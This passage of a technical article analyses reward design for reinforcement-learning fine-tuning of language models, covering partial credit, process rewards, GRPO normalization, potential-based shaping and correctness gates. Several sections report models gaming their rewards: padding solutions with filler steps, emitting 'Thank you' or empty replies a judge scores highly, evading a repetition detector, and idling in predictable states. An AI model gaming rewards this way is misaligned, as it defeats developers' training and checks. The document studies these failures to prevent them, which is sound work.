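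The method nevertheless did well in their tests. These are the results on OmniDocBench, a public benchmark for document parsing:

| Training | Text (edit distance, lower is better) | Formulas | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.0358 | 92.61 | 89.30 |
| Plain scores as rewards | 0.0238 | 93.93 | 91.70 |
| Growing exponent | 0.0125 | 94.70 | 93.01 |

On a harder benchmark that Wang and colleagues built, the growing exponent raised the table score from 87.21 to 90.60 and the formula score from 87.69 to 92.88. It also sped up training, with the model reaching a table score of 91 on held-out examples after about 587 steps, compared with about 1,070 for the plain reward.

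Whether the exponent has to grow is less certain. Fixed exponents of 2, 4 and 8 gave table scores of 92.1, 91.9 and 92.3, all better than the plain reward and somewhat worse than the schedule. The scores show no clear trend as the exponent increases, so differences of a few tenths may be noise, including the 0.28 points Wang and colleagues attribute to adjusting the schedule for recent variation.

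In a smaller comparison, replacing each score with its rank in the group gave 88.32 overall, compared with 92.18 for the growing exponent. The size of the differences between scores therefore seems to provide useful information beyond their order.

None of these ablations includes an all-or-nothing reward. The model was also good at the task before reinforcement learning began, and Wang and colleagues had removed examples on which all eight trial attempts scored zero or all eight were perfect. The results are therefore evidence about late training, when most outputs are nearly right, and not about a model that has yet to produce a correct table.

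### Partial credit for recorded web tasks

In *X-Tree*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward on tasks that take many steps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on recordings of earlier attempts to operate websites, without access to the live sites. Their program finds short sequences of actions that recur in the recordings and tend to appear in successful ones, and merges them into longer sequences to form a tree. One sequence fills in two dates and clicks "apply".

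Each sequence becomes an exercise. The model sees the recording up to the point where the sequence begins and tries to continue it, and the exercise ends at the first action that differs from the recording. The reward is

$$r=0.7\cdot\frac{\text{steps matched}}{\text{steps in the sequence}}+0.3\,(1+0.5d)\,c$$

where $c$ is 1 if the model completes the sequence and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the number of levels of merging in the sequence. For a three-step sequence with $d=2$, completing it earns 1.3 and getting only the first step right earns 0.23.

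The trained model completed 22.9% of 694 tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, compared with 18.2% when trained with a binary reward. But the binary run seems to have differed in more than the reward. Although the caption of one ablation table describes the data as identical, other tables label the binary run as training on whole recordings. The full method used short sequences and a bonus for completing them.

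A run that also used whole recordings but gave credit for each matching step is a closer comparison. It scored 19.9%, 1.7 points (about 12 tasks) above the binary reward. The gap was 1.1 points under the benchmark's official scoring, which is slightly stricter.

Cheng and colleagues used groups of only two attempts, which makes this result harder to interpret. With two attempts, GRPO's standard rescaling turns a reward difference of any size into advantages of +1 and −1. The completion bonus therefore shouldn't matter, because an attempt that completes the sequence has already matched more steps than one that doesn't. Yet the run without the bonus scored 20.7%, 2.2 points below the full method. If the trainer used the standard rescaling, that drop probably came from chance or some other difference between the runs, and a gap of 1.7 points could easily have the same explanation.

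The choice of sequences also mattered. When the program merged actions at random but kept the same form of reward, the model scored 17.9%, slightly below the binary run. Partial credit alone therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement on this task.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a version for tasks with a live environment, where a program can check whether each attempt succeeds. Attempts earn a bonus for carrying out sequences from the tree, and the bonus shrinks as more of the group succeeds. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, the bonus has a weight of 0.75 when every attempt fails. In a group of eight, one success reduces the weight to 0.52, and four successes reduce it to zero.

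If partial credit matters most when successes are rare, the bonus should help small groups more than large ones. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the bonus raised scores on three test sets by an average of 3.9 points with groups of four, 2.4 with groups of eight and 1.1 with groups of sixteen. Groups of two didn't fit this pattern, gaining only 1.6 points. Success rates also varied by several points between repeated runs, especially in the smallest groups, so the pattern is only suggestive.

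On task types the model hadn't trained on, a bonus based on randomly merged sequences did at least as well as the real one. The success rate was 26.7% with random merges, 25.6% with the real bonus, and 22.8% with no bonus. Part of the benefit may therefore come simply from telling failed attempts apart, even by a fairly arbitrary standard.

### What to measure before choosing

A developer can check much of this before training by sampling eight attempts at each of a few hundred prompts and scoring them with and without partial credit. The most useful measurement is probably the share of prompts with no fully correct attempt. If that share is low, the model can already learn plenty from an all-or-nothing reward, and partial credit adds a risk of stalling for little benefit. If nearly every prompt has no fully correct attempt, the developer needs partial credit, easier prompts or many more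 attempts per prompt.

Eight failures at a single prompt prove very little, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing eight times in a row. The developer has to sample more to tell whether the model succeeds rarely or never. After 300 failures in a row, the success rate is probably below 1%.

The accuracy of each leaf is more informative than the average. If the model reads the vendor correctly on 95% of invoices and the date on 5%, it resembles the model in the two-instruction experiment that followed one instruction much more often than the other. The developer can then check, across attempts at the same invoices, whether the date is right more often when most other leaves are right or when most of them are wrong. If the date is right more often in the better attempts, reinforcing them should also help with the date. If it is right less often, partial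 credit may teach the model to get the date wrong.

These relationships can change as the model learns, so it helps to keep tracking the share of perfect objects alongside the average partial score. If the average keeps rising while the share of perfect objects stays flat, training may be converging on partly correct answers. If some groups still contain a perfect object at that point, the developer can switch to an all-or-nothing reward or raise the exponent. If none do, an all-or-nothing reward would give GRPO no learning signal, and it would be better to give the difficult leaves more weight or add examples that get them right.

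## What it means for the final answer to bound step rewards

When a developer also rewards the steps toward an answer, small step rewards can add up to more than the reward for the answer. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and each step that a checker approves earns 0.1. A model that misreads the Acme invoice but takes 12 approved steps earns 1.2, while one that writes the correct object without any approved steps earns 1. Training then favours the wrong answer, and each additional approved step strengthens that preference.

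### Models that repeat approved steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem early on in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A correct final answer earned a reward of 5, and a process reward model, a second language model trained to judge partial solutions, added a score of up to 1 for each step. To label the judge's training data, they had a larger model complete each partial solution eight times and counted the latest step as correct if any completion reached the right answer.

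The trained model learned to pad its solutions. In one example, it worked through a question about a number sequence and then kept adding steps that each contained a single word or an emoji. "Step nothing" scored only 0.13, but the attempt had enough steps for its total reward to reach 146. The model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 24.90% before training to 11.16% after one pass through the data, and it got worse in later passes.

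Dividing the step rewards by the number of steps, or subtracting a fixed penalty for each step, does not always stop padding from raising the reward. Gao and colleagues tested both methods on correct solutions that they had padded. With the fixed penalty, solutions padded with nonsense or with copies of a middle step still scored higher than the originals. When the last sentence was repeated often enough, the padded solution scored higher under both methods, probably because the judge gives each copy of a good sentence a high score.

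Their own remedies are called Clip and Delta. Let $p_k$ be the judge's score after step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from the score and replaces any positive result with 0:

$$r_k=\min(p_k-\eta,\;0)$$

With a threshold of 0.8, scores of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9 become rewards of 0, −0.2 and 0. An extra step earns at most 0, so padding no longer increases the total reward.

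Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score:

$$r_k=\begin{cases}p_k-p_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ p_{K-1} & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K\end{cases}$$

The last step gets no process reward because the reward for the final answer already covers it. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, their rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.8. These add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, because the later scores cancel. The rewards from any step $k$ onward add up to $p_k$ in the same way, however many steps follow. PPO updates each step according to the rewards from that point on, so a step benefits from its own score but not from extra steps added after it.

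These are the results on MATH, with greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token) and with random sampling:

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With raw step scores (after one pass) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both remedies prevented the collapse, but they improved little on the answer-only reward. Gao and colleagues also compared the combined method with the answer-only reward on five other models. Across all six, the combined method raised greedy accuracy on MATH by an average of 0.4 points, though one model did worse. It raised sampled accuracy by an average of 1.2 points, and every model improved. This consistency suggests that the gain in sampled accuracy is real, but it is small given that the method requires training and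 running a judge.

### Three senses of "bounded"

Gao and colleagues say they aim to set an upper bound on the total reward of any trajectory. A developer who says that step rewards are bounded might mean this, or might mean one of at least two stronger properties.

The weakest bound is a fixed cap on the total step reward in one attempt. A developer can achieve this by rewarding each milestone only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus stops rewards from accumulating but can still change which trajectories score highest. If the cap is 2 and a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer with 2 in step rewards still scores higher than a correct answer with none.

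Dominance means that every correct trajectory outscores every wrong one. Write the reward as

$$R=O+\lambda P$$

where $O$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, $P$ is the step credit, and $\lambda$ is its weight. If $P$ lies between $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$, the worst correct trajectory earns $1+\lambda P_{\min}$ and the best wrong one earns $\lambda P_{\max}$. The first exceeds the second exactly when

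$$\lambda\,(P_{\max}-P_{\min})<1$$

If $P$ is the share of steps that the checker approves, its range is 1, so any weight below 1 works. If $P$ counts approved steps, as in the opening example, no positive weight is small enough unless the developer limits the number of steps. At 0.1 per step, a tie first becomes possible at ten steps.

An outcome-bounded process reward is a step reward that satisfies dominance. The condition above assumes that the answer is either right or wrong. When answers can be partly correct, the scores of two answers may differ by much less than 1, so the limit on step credit becomes stricter.

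Clip sets an upper limit on the total step reward but no lower limit, so it doesn't guarantee dominance. Under Gao and colleagues' weights, a correct answer earns 5. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.2 gets a reward of −0.6, so a correct solution with ten such steps would earn 5 − 6 = −1. That is less than the 0 earned by a wrong solution whose steps all pass the threshold. Delta does guarantee dominance under these weights, because its step rewards add up to between 0 and 1.

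Dominance ensures that correct attempts rank above wrong ones within a GRPO group, but GRPO may still reinforce wrong attempts. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 and a group has one correct attempt with no step credit, two wrong attempts with full step credit and one wrong attempt with none. Their rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.74, but the two wrong attempts with full step credit get 0.49 each, so GRPO makes them more likely too. With an answer-only reward, each wrong attempt would get −0.58. Giving step credit only when the final answer is correct would prevent this.

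The strongest of the three properties is preservation of the ranking of policies. A policy is the model's whole way of behaving, with all its probabilities, and training tries to find one with a high average reward. To preserve the ranking, a reward must give a higher average to whichever policy has the higher success rate. Dominance isn't enough for this. With a weight of 0.5, consider two policies:

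| Policy | Success rate | Average step credit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 55% | 1 | 0.55 + 0.5 = 1.05 |

Every correct attempt outscores every wrong one, yet policy B, which is wrong more often, has the higher average. B would still beat A if B's success rate were only 11%. In general, if step credit runs from 0 to 1, it can make up for a success rate that is lower by almost $\lambda$.

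If a model can in principle answer every prompt correctly every time, dominance ensures that a policy that sometimes fails can't have the highest possible reward, because replacing its wrong attempts with correct ones would raise the average. But the choice during training is usually between imperfect policies, and dominance still allows the less accurate one to earn a higher average reward.

### Step rewards that cancel out

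Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of step reward that does preserve the ranking. The developer first chooses a potential, which is a function $\Phi$ that gives every state a number, usually an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

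$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards.

The proof takes a few lines. Consider an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. Its extra rewards, discounted and added together, are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential of every final state is 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This number depends on the prompt and not on anything the model does. Shaping therefore shifts the average reward of every policy by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

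The requirement about final states applies to tasks that end after a finite number of steps, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which attributes it to 2017 work by Grześ. Apart from this requirement, the potential can be any function, even a misleading one, and can change during training.

For the invoice, suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.4 once the model has found the table of items, 0.8 once it has read every row, and 0 again after the final answer. With $\gamma=1$, an attempt that goes through these stages earns 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8, which add up to 0. An attempt that never finds the table earns 0 at every step, so its total is also 0. A model that finds the table, loses its place and finds it again earns 0.4, −0.4 and 0.4, so it gains nothing by repeating the step.

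Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the developer knows more about the task, adding any reward other than a difference in potential can make a worse policy optimal, except when the addition only multiplies the original rewards by a positive constant. A fixed bonus for each approved step therefore has no general guarantee of keeping the best policy optimal, though it may be harmless on a particular task.

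The guarantee has a drawback for GRPO. If the trainer adds up each attempt's rewards before comparing the attempts, shaping adds the same number to all of them. Subtracting the group mean then removes that number, so the model learns exactly what it would have learned without step rewards. A group in which every attempt fails still produces no update.

Algorithms that assign credit step by step can benefit more. Ng and colleagues report that suitable potentials substantially reduce learning time. Several older algorithms estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that shaping produces the same updates in these algorithms as starting their estimates from the potential. A good potential can therefore speed up learning by giving them better starting estimates. GRPO keeps no such estimates,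 so it can't benefit in this way.

A developer can restore a learning signal by letting the final state keep a nonzero potential, but this gives up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), a reward model scores the reasoning so far, and each step reward is the change in that score. The prompt has a score of 0, so the step rewards for a complete response add up to its final score. GRPO can learn from this total because it differs between attempts. The paper presents a theorem that the optimal policy stays the same, but by Grześ's condition, this isn't guaranteed in general when the final score varies between attempts.

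Delta's rewards cancel, as in potential-based shaping, but it doesn't preserve the ranking either. Under shaping with $\gamma=1$, the extra rewards from any point onward add up to minus the potential of the current state, whatever the model writes next. Under Delta, they add up to the score of the next step, so the model can gain by choosing a step that the judge scores higher. With a weight of 5 on the final answer, a step that scores 1 and leads to a correct answer half the time is worth 3.5, while a step that scores 0 and leads to a correct answer 69% of the time is worth 3.45. Delta therefore favours the first step, although the second is more likely to lead to a correct answer.

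### Why a small weight doesn't mean a small update

Reducing $\lambda$ satisfies dominance and limits how much success a policy can trade for step credit. Under GRPO, however, it may make no difference in groups where every attempt fails.

Suppose four attempts are all wrong and earn step rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Their mean is 0.025 and their standard deviation is about 0.011, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Step rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give exactly the same advantages. When every attempt has the same outcome, the reward is a constant plus $\lambda P$. Subtracting the mean removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$:

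$$A_i=\frac{\lambda P_i-\lambda\,\mathrm{mean}(P)}{\lambda\,\mathrm{std}(P)}=\frac{P_i-\mathrm{mean}(P)}{\mathrm{std}(P)}$$

The small constant that implementations add to the denominator prevents this only when the rewards are extremely close together.

Outliers show the same effect. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of $G$ attempts can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, however large the reward. Even a tiny reward can reach that limit. If eight attempts all fail and only one earns a step reward, of 0.01, its advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65. An answer-only reward would give the same advantage to one correct attempt among seven failures. The cancellation also occurs when every attempt is correct, so GRPO can push the model away from a correct attempt only because the checker approved fewer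 of its steps.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested this on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Completing a task earned a reward of 10. At each step, the model also predicted its next observation and earned a step reward of $\lambda$ times the change in its prediction accuracy. These step rewards cancel over an episode much as in potential-based shaping, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ they could never add more than 0.1 to the total.

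Training with this reward still made the model's performance collapse. A 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on about 49.5% of tasks when trained without the step reward and about 1% when trained with it. The model trained with it learned to stay in situations where it could predict the next observation perfectly, and it used up all 50 steps of each episode without finishing the task. Weights of 0.01 and 0.03 also led to collapse, with advantages about as large as before. In all, eleven runs with various model sizes, weights and group sizes collapsed.

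The collapse seems to reinforce itself. When every attempt in a group fails, their rewards differ only through the step rewards and a small penalty for invalid actions, and GRPO enlarges these differences. The model then favours predictable situations and succeeds less often, which produces more groups in which every attempt fails.

Two details limit how far this result carries over to other designs. Wang's potential scores the model's own predictions as well as the task's state, so the theorem about policy ranking doesn't apply. The trainer also normalized individual steps, pooling up to 200 of them from four attempts. That calculation didn't use the cap on an episode's total, and the larger pool allowed advantages between 5 and 9, higher than any group of four totals could produce.

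Wang then removed only the division by the standard deviation, and the success rate rose from about 1% to 51.6%. A run with neither the division nor the step reward reached 52.6%, so the step reward was no longer harmful but didn't appear to help. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%. Most of these comparisons rest on a single run each, though the gap between collapse and recovery is far too large to be ordinary noise.

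Without division by the standard deviation, the four failed attempts with step rewards of 0.01 to 0.04 would have advantages between −0.015 and 0.015, and the developer's choice of weight would again affect the size of the advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division, among other changes, and Bay and Yearick identify this as the difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO that changes the training objective.

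The division can also magnify errors in a judge's scores. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error of the normalized updates has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards. In experiments with a noisy learned reward, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved the quality and variety of the model's writing. Removing it made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. Step scores from a learned judge are more like the noisy case, especially when several failed attempts differ only slightly.

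### Judging a solution by its worst step

A developer can also prevent step rewards from piling up by not adding them. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, present a method called PURE that values a solution by its worst step. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return for step $t$, which is the amount of future reward that training credits to it, is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w\end{cases}$$

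Suppose three steps score 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7. Under the usual sum, their returns are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, so the first step gets a high return even though the second is a clear mistake. Under PURE, each step up to and including the mistake gets the minimum score, −0.6, and the step after it gets 0. Adding more good steps can't raise that minimum.

In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that rises steeply as the score falls:

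$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i$$

Cheng and colleagues set $T$ to 0.1, which in this example puts more than 99.9% of the weight on the mistake. The trainer can then sum the weighted scores as usual and get almost exactly the minimum.

Using the minimum step score limits the step reward to the range of a single score, however long the solution is, but it doesn't guarantee that the final answer dominates. A wrong solution still gets a high minimum if the judge misses its mistakes, and a correct one can get a low minimum because of a single harsh score. If scores run from −1 to 1, the minimum can vary by 2, so even adding 1 for a correct answer wouldn't guarantee dominance.

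Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a judge that they had trained on human labels for individual steps. One version of the reward used only the step scores, one used only the final answers, and one used the step scores plus the final answers for a tenth of the problems. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, using each run's best checkpoint:

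| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Final answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step scores only | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| Step scores and a tenth of the answers | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The 53.3% average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B depends heavily on one small test, AMC23. Its scores move in steps of 2.5 points, so it probably has 40 questions. The mixed reward got 82.5% on it and the answer-only reward got 60%, a difference of nine questions. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed reward averaged 46.0% and the answer-only reward averaged 45.3%. The advantage of the mixed reward is more convincing for the other two models, where it is still about 3.5 points without AMC23.

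Training with step scores also matched the answer-only reward's accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many training steps. Faster learning is the main attraction of step rewards, and PURE seems to have achieved it without the immediate failure that came with summing the scores. When Cheng and colleagues used the ordinary sum with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at step 25, with or without final-answer rewards. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below the untrained model's.

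Using the lowest step score as the reward delayed exploitation of the judge but didn't prevent it. With step scores alone, training began to fail at step 270, when the step reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to write "Thank you" or nothing at all. The judge processes text from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow, so it gave these empty replies high scores. A reward based on the worst step is vulnerable to such replies because they contain no bad step. Including final answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable in the main comparison.

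Another run collapsed even though it also rewarded correct final answers. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores while training Qwen2.5-7B. At step 361, the answer checker began accepting some very long, repetitive responses because their final answers were correct. By step 365, the model's accuracy had collapsed. The researchers tried giving no credit to responses that their repetition detector caught, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

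Dominance wouldn't have prevented this failure, because the repetitive responses met the only standard the checker applied. Limiting step rewards keeps them from outweighing the final answer, but it doesn't address faults that the final check ignores.

### How much weight to give the steps

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared different weights directly. They used GRPO with five attempts per prompt to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their process reward is the share of steps whose calculations match a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The total reward is

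$$R=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)O$$

Here, increasing the step weight $\lambda$ also reduces the weight on the answer. If we ignore the length penalty, a correct answer with no step credit earns $1-\lambda$ and a wrong one with full step credit earns $\lambda$, so correct answers always earn more than wrong ones only if $\lambda$ is below 0.5.

| Weight on steps | Dominance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
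| 0 (answer only) | Yes | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | Yes | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | No (a tie is possible) | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | No | 61.10% |
| 1 (steps only) | No | 63.73% |

The two rewards that satisfy dominance did worst. Palandye and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they describe the differences as indicative. The ten-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 130 of the 1,319 test questions. A gap that large is hard to attribute to the choice of test questions, but another training run could still give a different result.

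The weight of 0.1 unexpectedly scored below both the answer-only reward and the weight of 0.5. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted. GRPO's rescaling makes the weights harder to interpret, because the difference between 0.1 and 0.9 matters only in groups with both right and wrong attempts. The rescaling doesn't explain why a little step credit would be worse than none, but a single unlucky run might explain it.

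The steps-only model also had faults that its accuracy doesn't reflect. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the answer-only model and 60% for the model with a weight of 0.9. Its solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions. Rewarding individual calculations apparently did more to improve the model's calculations than its ability to combine them into a coherent argument.

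The steps-only reward's high accuracy probably depends on how closely its step checks are tied to the final answer. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer, so a model that matches every reference step has normally solved the problem. The program also compares numbers with a known solution, which makes it harder to exploit than a learned judge. On the invoice, finding the right table is much weaker evidence that the quantities are correct, and a model could earn that credit on every attempt without producing a correct object.

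## Paying for steps only when the final answer is correct

A developer can stop good steps from making up for a wrong invoice by giving step credit only when the final object is correct. This is a correctness gate. It works like the gates on valid JSON or on the tool name, but the condition is the final answer. Let $O$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the step credit $P$ lie between 0 and 1. The reward is

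$$R=O+\lambda OP$$

A wrong attempt earns 0 whatever its steps, while a correct one earns between 1 and $1+\lambda$, depending on its steps. The gate therefore satisfies dominance for any positive $\lambda$, whereas an ungated bonus of $\lambda P$ does so only when $\lambda < 1$.

The gate also keeps GRPO from reinforcing a wrong attempt for its good steps, which can happen with an ungated bonus even when it satisfies dominance. When every attempt is correct, an answer-only reward gives no update, but a gated reward can still favour the attempts with better steps.

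### Three versions of the gate

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reason about a programming problem and then write a program. The model receives 1 point if its program passes every test. A reward model adds up to 1 point for the reasoning, but only if the program passes. Correct formatting adds 1 point whether or not the program works.

Fan and colleagues had a larger model write out its reasoning and then either improve it or add flaws to it. They trained the reward model to prefer the better version. The resulting reward model is a weak judge of reasoning. It picked the better version in 62.6% of 219 hand-checked pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

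Even so, the gated reward improved average scores. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B averaged 50.4% on coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training with a reward for test results and formatting alone, and 58.5% when the gated reasoning score was added. In a similar experiment on mathematics, the average was 48.0% with the answer-only reward and 51.5% with the gated reward.

Fan and colleagues also tried removing the gate, so that wrong programs earned the reasoning score too. Reasoning scores rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps, while performance on coding problems stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, did better than no gate but worse than the strict one. The ungated bonus had a weight of 1, which is barely too large to satisfy dominance, because a wrong program with a perfect reasoning score ties with a correct program whose reasoning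 scores 0. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a smaller ungated bonus would also fail.

Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, replaced the reward model with fixed rules. They trained models to answer questions about images and diagrams in numbered steps, each ending in a result. A program compares these results, in order, with those of a stored correct solution, and $P$ is the share of the model's steps that match. The full reward is

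$$R=0.10F+0.25\,O+0.75\,OP\,(1+0.15\,C)$$

where $F$ is 1 for correct formatting and $C$ is 1 if the last step agrees with the reported answer.

The program divides by the number of steps the model wrote, so padding a solution can't raise its score. But it doesn't penalize missing steps, so a response with a single step that states the right answer earns full step credit if the stored solution also contains that result. A correct solution that takes a different route from the stored one may match few of its steps and earn much less, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

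The trained models beat the untrained ones by an average of 3.6 to 4.4 points on four benchmarks. But the training also included supervised fine-tuning and exercises in spotting errors, and no experiment used an answer-only reward for comparison. The results therefore don't show how much rewarding steps only when the final answer is correct contributed to the gain.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaPRL*, simply multiply the two scores:

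$$R=OP$$

One method trains models to answer questions about large images by repeatedly choosing a region to enlarge. A judge model gives each search a process score by comparing it with a record of how a person searched the same image. The answer has no separate reward, so a correct answer with a process score of 0.05 receives a reward of only 0.05.

The difference between the three formulas matters most for correct answers with poor steps. Consider an invented group with two wrong attempts and two correct ones, whose process scores are 0.1 and 1. If all four are well formatted and consistent, GRPO gives these advantages:

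| Reward | Each wrong attempt | Correct, process score 0.1 | Correct, process score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ReCode | −0.93 | 0.39 | 1.46 |
| StructReward | −0.80 | −0.06 | 1.65 |
| HaPRL | −0.65 | −0.42 | 1.72 |

ReCode's reward still makes the correct attempt with poor steps more likely, StructReward's barely changes its probability, and HaPRL's makes it less likely. Discouraging a correct answer makes sense if it was a lucky guess, but not if the judge misread a sound solution. Such low process scores are probably uncommon in HaPRL's own setting, where the models that Chen and colleagues evaluated had average process scores above 80 out of 100 on their correct answers.

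Chen and colleagues compared their reward with an answer-only reward on four models, and theirs raised the average score of each by between 2.5 and 10.3 points more. The largest difference was for Qwen3-VL-4B, which scored 44.26% with their reward and 33.98% with the answer-only reward. This difference somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the initial fine-tuning had made the model worse and answer-only training didn't make up the loss. The original model scored 40.07% without any search.

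Most of the gain seems to come from the human records. When the judge scored searches without them, the average was 36.41%, only 2.4 points above the answer-only reward. When Chen and colleagues paired each search with the record for a different question, the average fell to 28.63%. They didn't test the reward without the gate.

The paper also reports that answer-only training made the model worse at searching. On the hardest benchmark, the model's accuracy rose from 6.60% to 8.49%, while the average process score of its correct answers fell from 71.5 to 65.6. But those accuracies imply a test of 106 questions, with seven correct answers before and nine after. Because the process scores are averages over so few searches, the drop is very weak evidence that the model got worse at searching.

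A strict gate can save a lot of computation early in training, when most attempts fail, because the judge has to score only the correct ones.

### What the gate still permits

The gate guarantees that any correct attempt outscores any wrong one (or at least ties, in HaPRL's case), but a less accurate policy can still have a higher average reward. The average is the success rate multiplied by one plus $\lambda$ times the average step credit of the correct attempts. With $\lambda=0.5$:

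| Policy | Success rate | Step credit when correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 55% | 1 | 0.55 × 1.5 = 0.825 |

This might happen if the judge gives long explanations higher scores and the model sometimes reaches its length limit before finishing the invoice. Each finished invoice would receive a higher reward, which could outweigh the reward lost to extra failures.

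The gate does limit how much accuracy a policy can give up for step credit and still earn a higher reward. Policy B could beat policy A with a success rate of only 11% without the gate, but needs more than 40% with it. This is because, under the gate, a policy with full step credit must succeed more than $1/(1+\lambda)$ times as often as one with none to earn a higher reward.

StructReward's weights let step credit make up for a much larger drop in success rate. A correct answer earns 0.25, plus up to 0.8625 for its steps, so $\lambda$ is 3.45. A policy with full step credit that succeeds about 14% of the time can therefore beat one with no step credit that succeeds 60% of the time. HaPRL's product sets no general limit on this drop, because a policy with three times the process score can come out ahead with just over a third of the success rate.

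A smaller $\lambda$ reduces this problem in the average reward. It has less effect in GRPO, because $\lambda$ cancels in groups where every attempt is correct.

### When every attempt is wrong

The main objection to the gate is that it doesn't help on the prompts where help is most needed. If every attempt at a prompt fails, every reward is 0 and GRPO produces no update, as with an answer-only reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method.

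Prompts on which every sampled attempt fails can make up most of the training data. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, these were 45.6% of the prompts in MATH and 82.9% in the harder DAPO-MATH collection. After one pass of GRPO training, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%. A model with 7 billion parameters did only slightly better.

Researchers have tried several ways to learn from these failures without letting step credit take over.

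#### Comparing wrong attempts with one another

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep step scores for wrong attempts but subtract their average. Their method is called PROGRS. If $S_i$ is the judge's overall score for the steps of attempt $i$, the advantage is

$$A_i=\begin{cases}A_i^{\text{outcome}}+\lambda S_i & \text{if correct}\\ A_i^{\text{outcome}}+\lambda\,(S_i-\bar S_{\text{wrong}}) & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

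where $\bar S_{\text{wrong}}$ is the mean score of the wrong attempts in the group. In one of their examples, the model wrongly assumes that four variables are equal and then reasons fluently to the wrong answer. The judge gives it 0.736. The mean for the wrong attempts is 0.643, so the bonus is only 0.093 before weighting. Wrong attempts with scores below the mean get a penalty, and all the bonuses and penalties for wrong attempts add up to zero.

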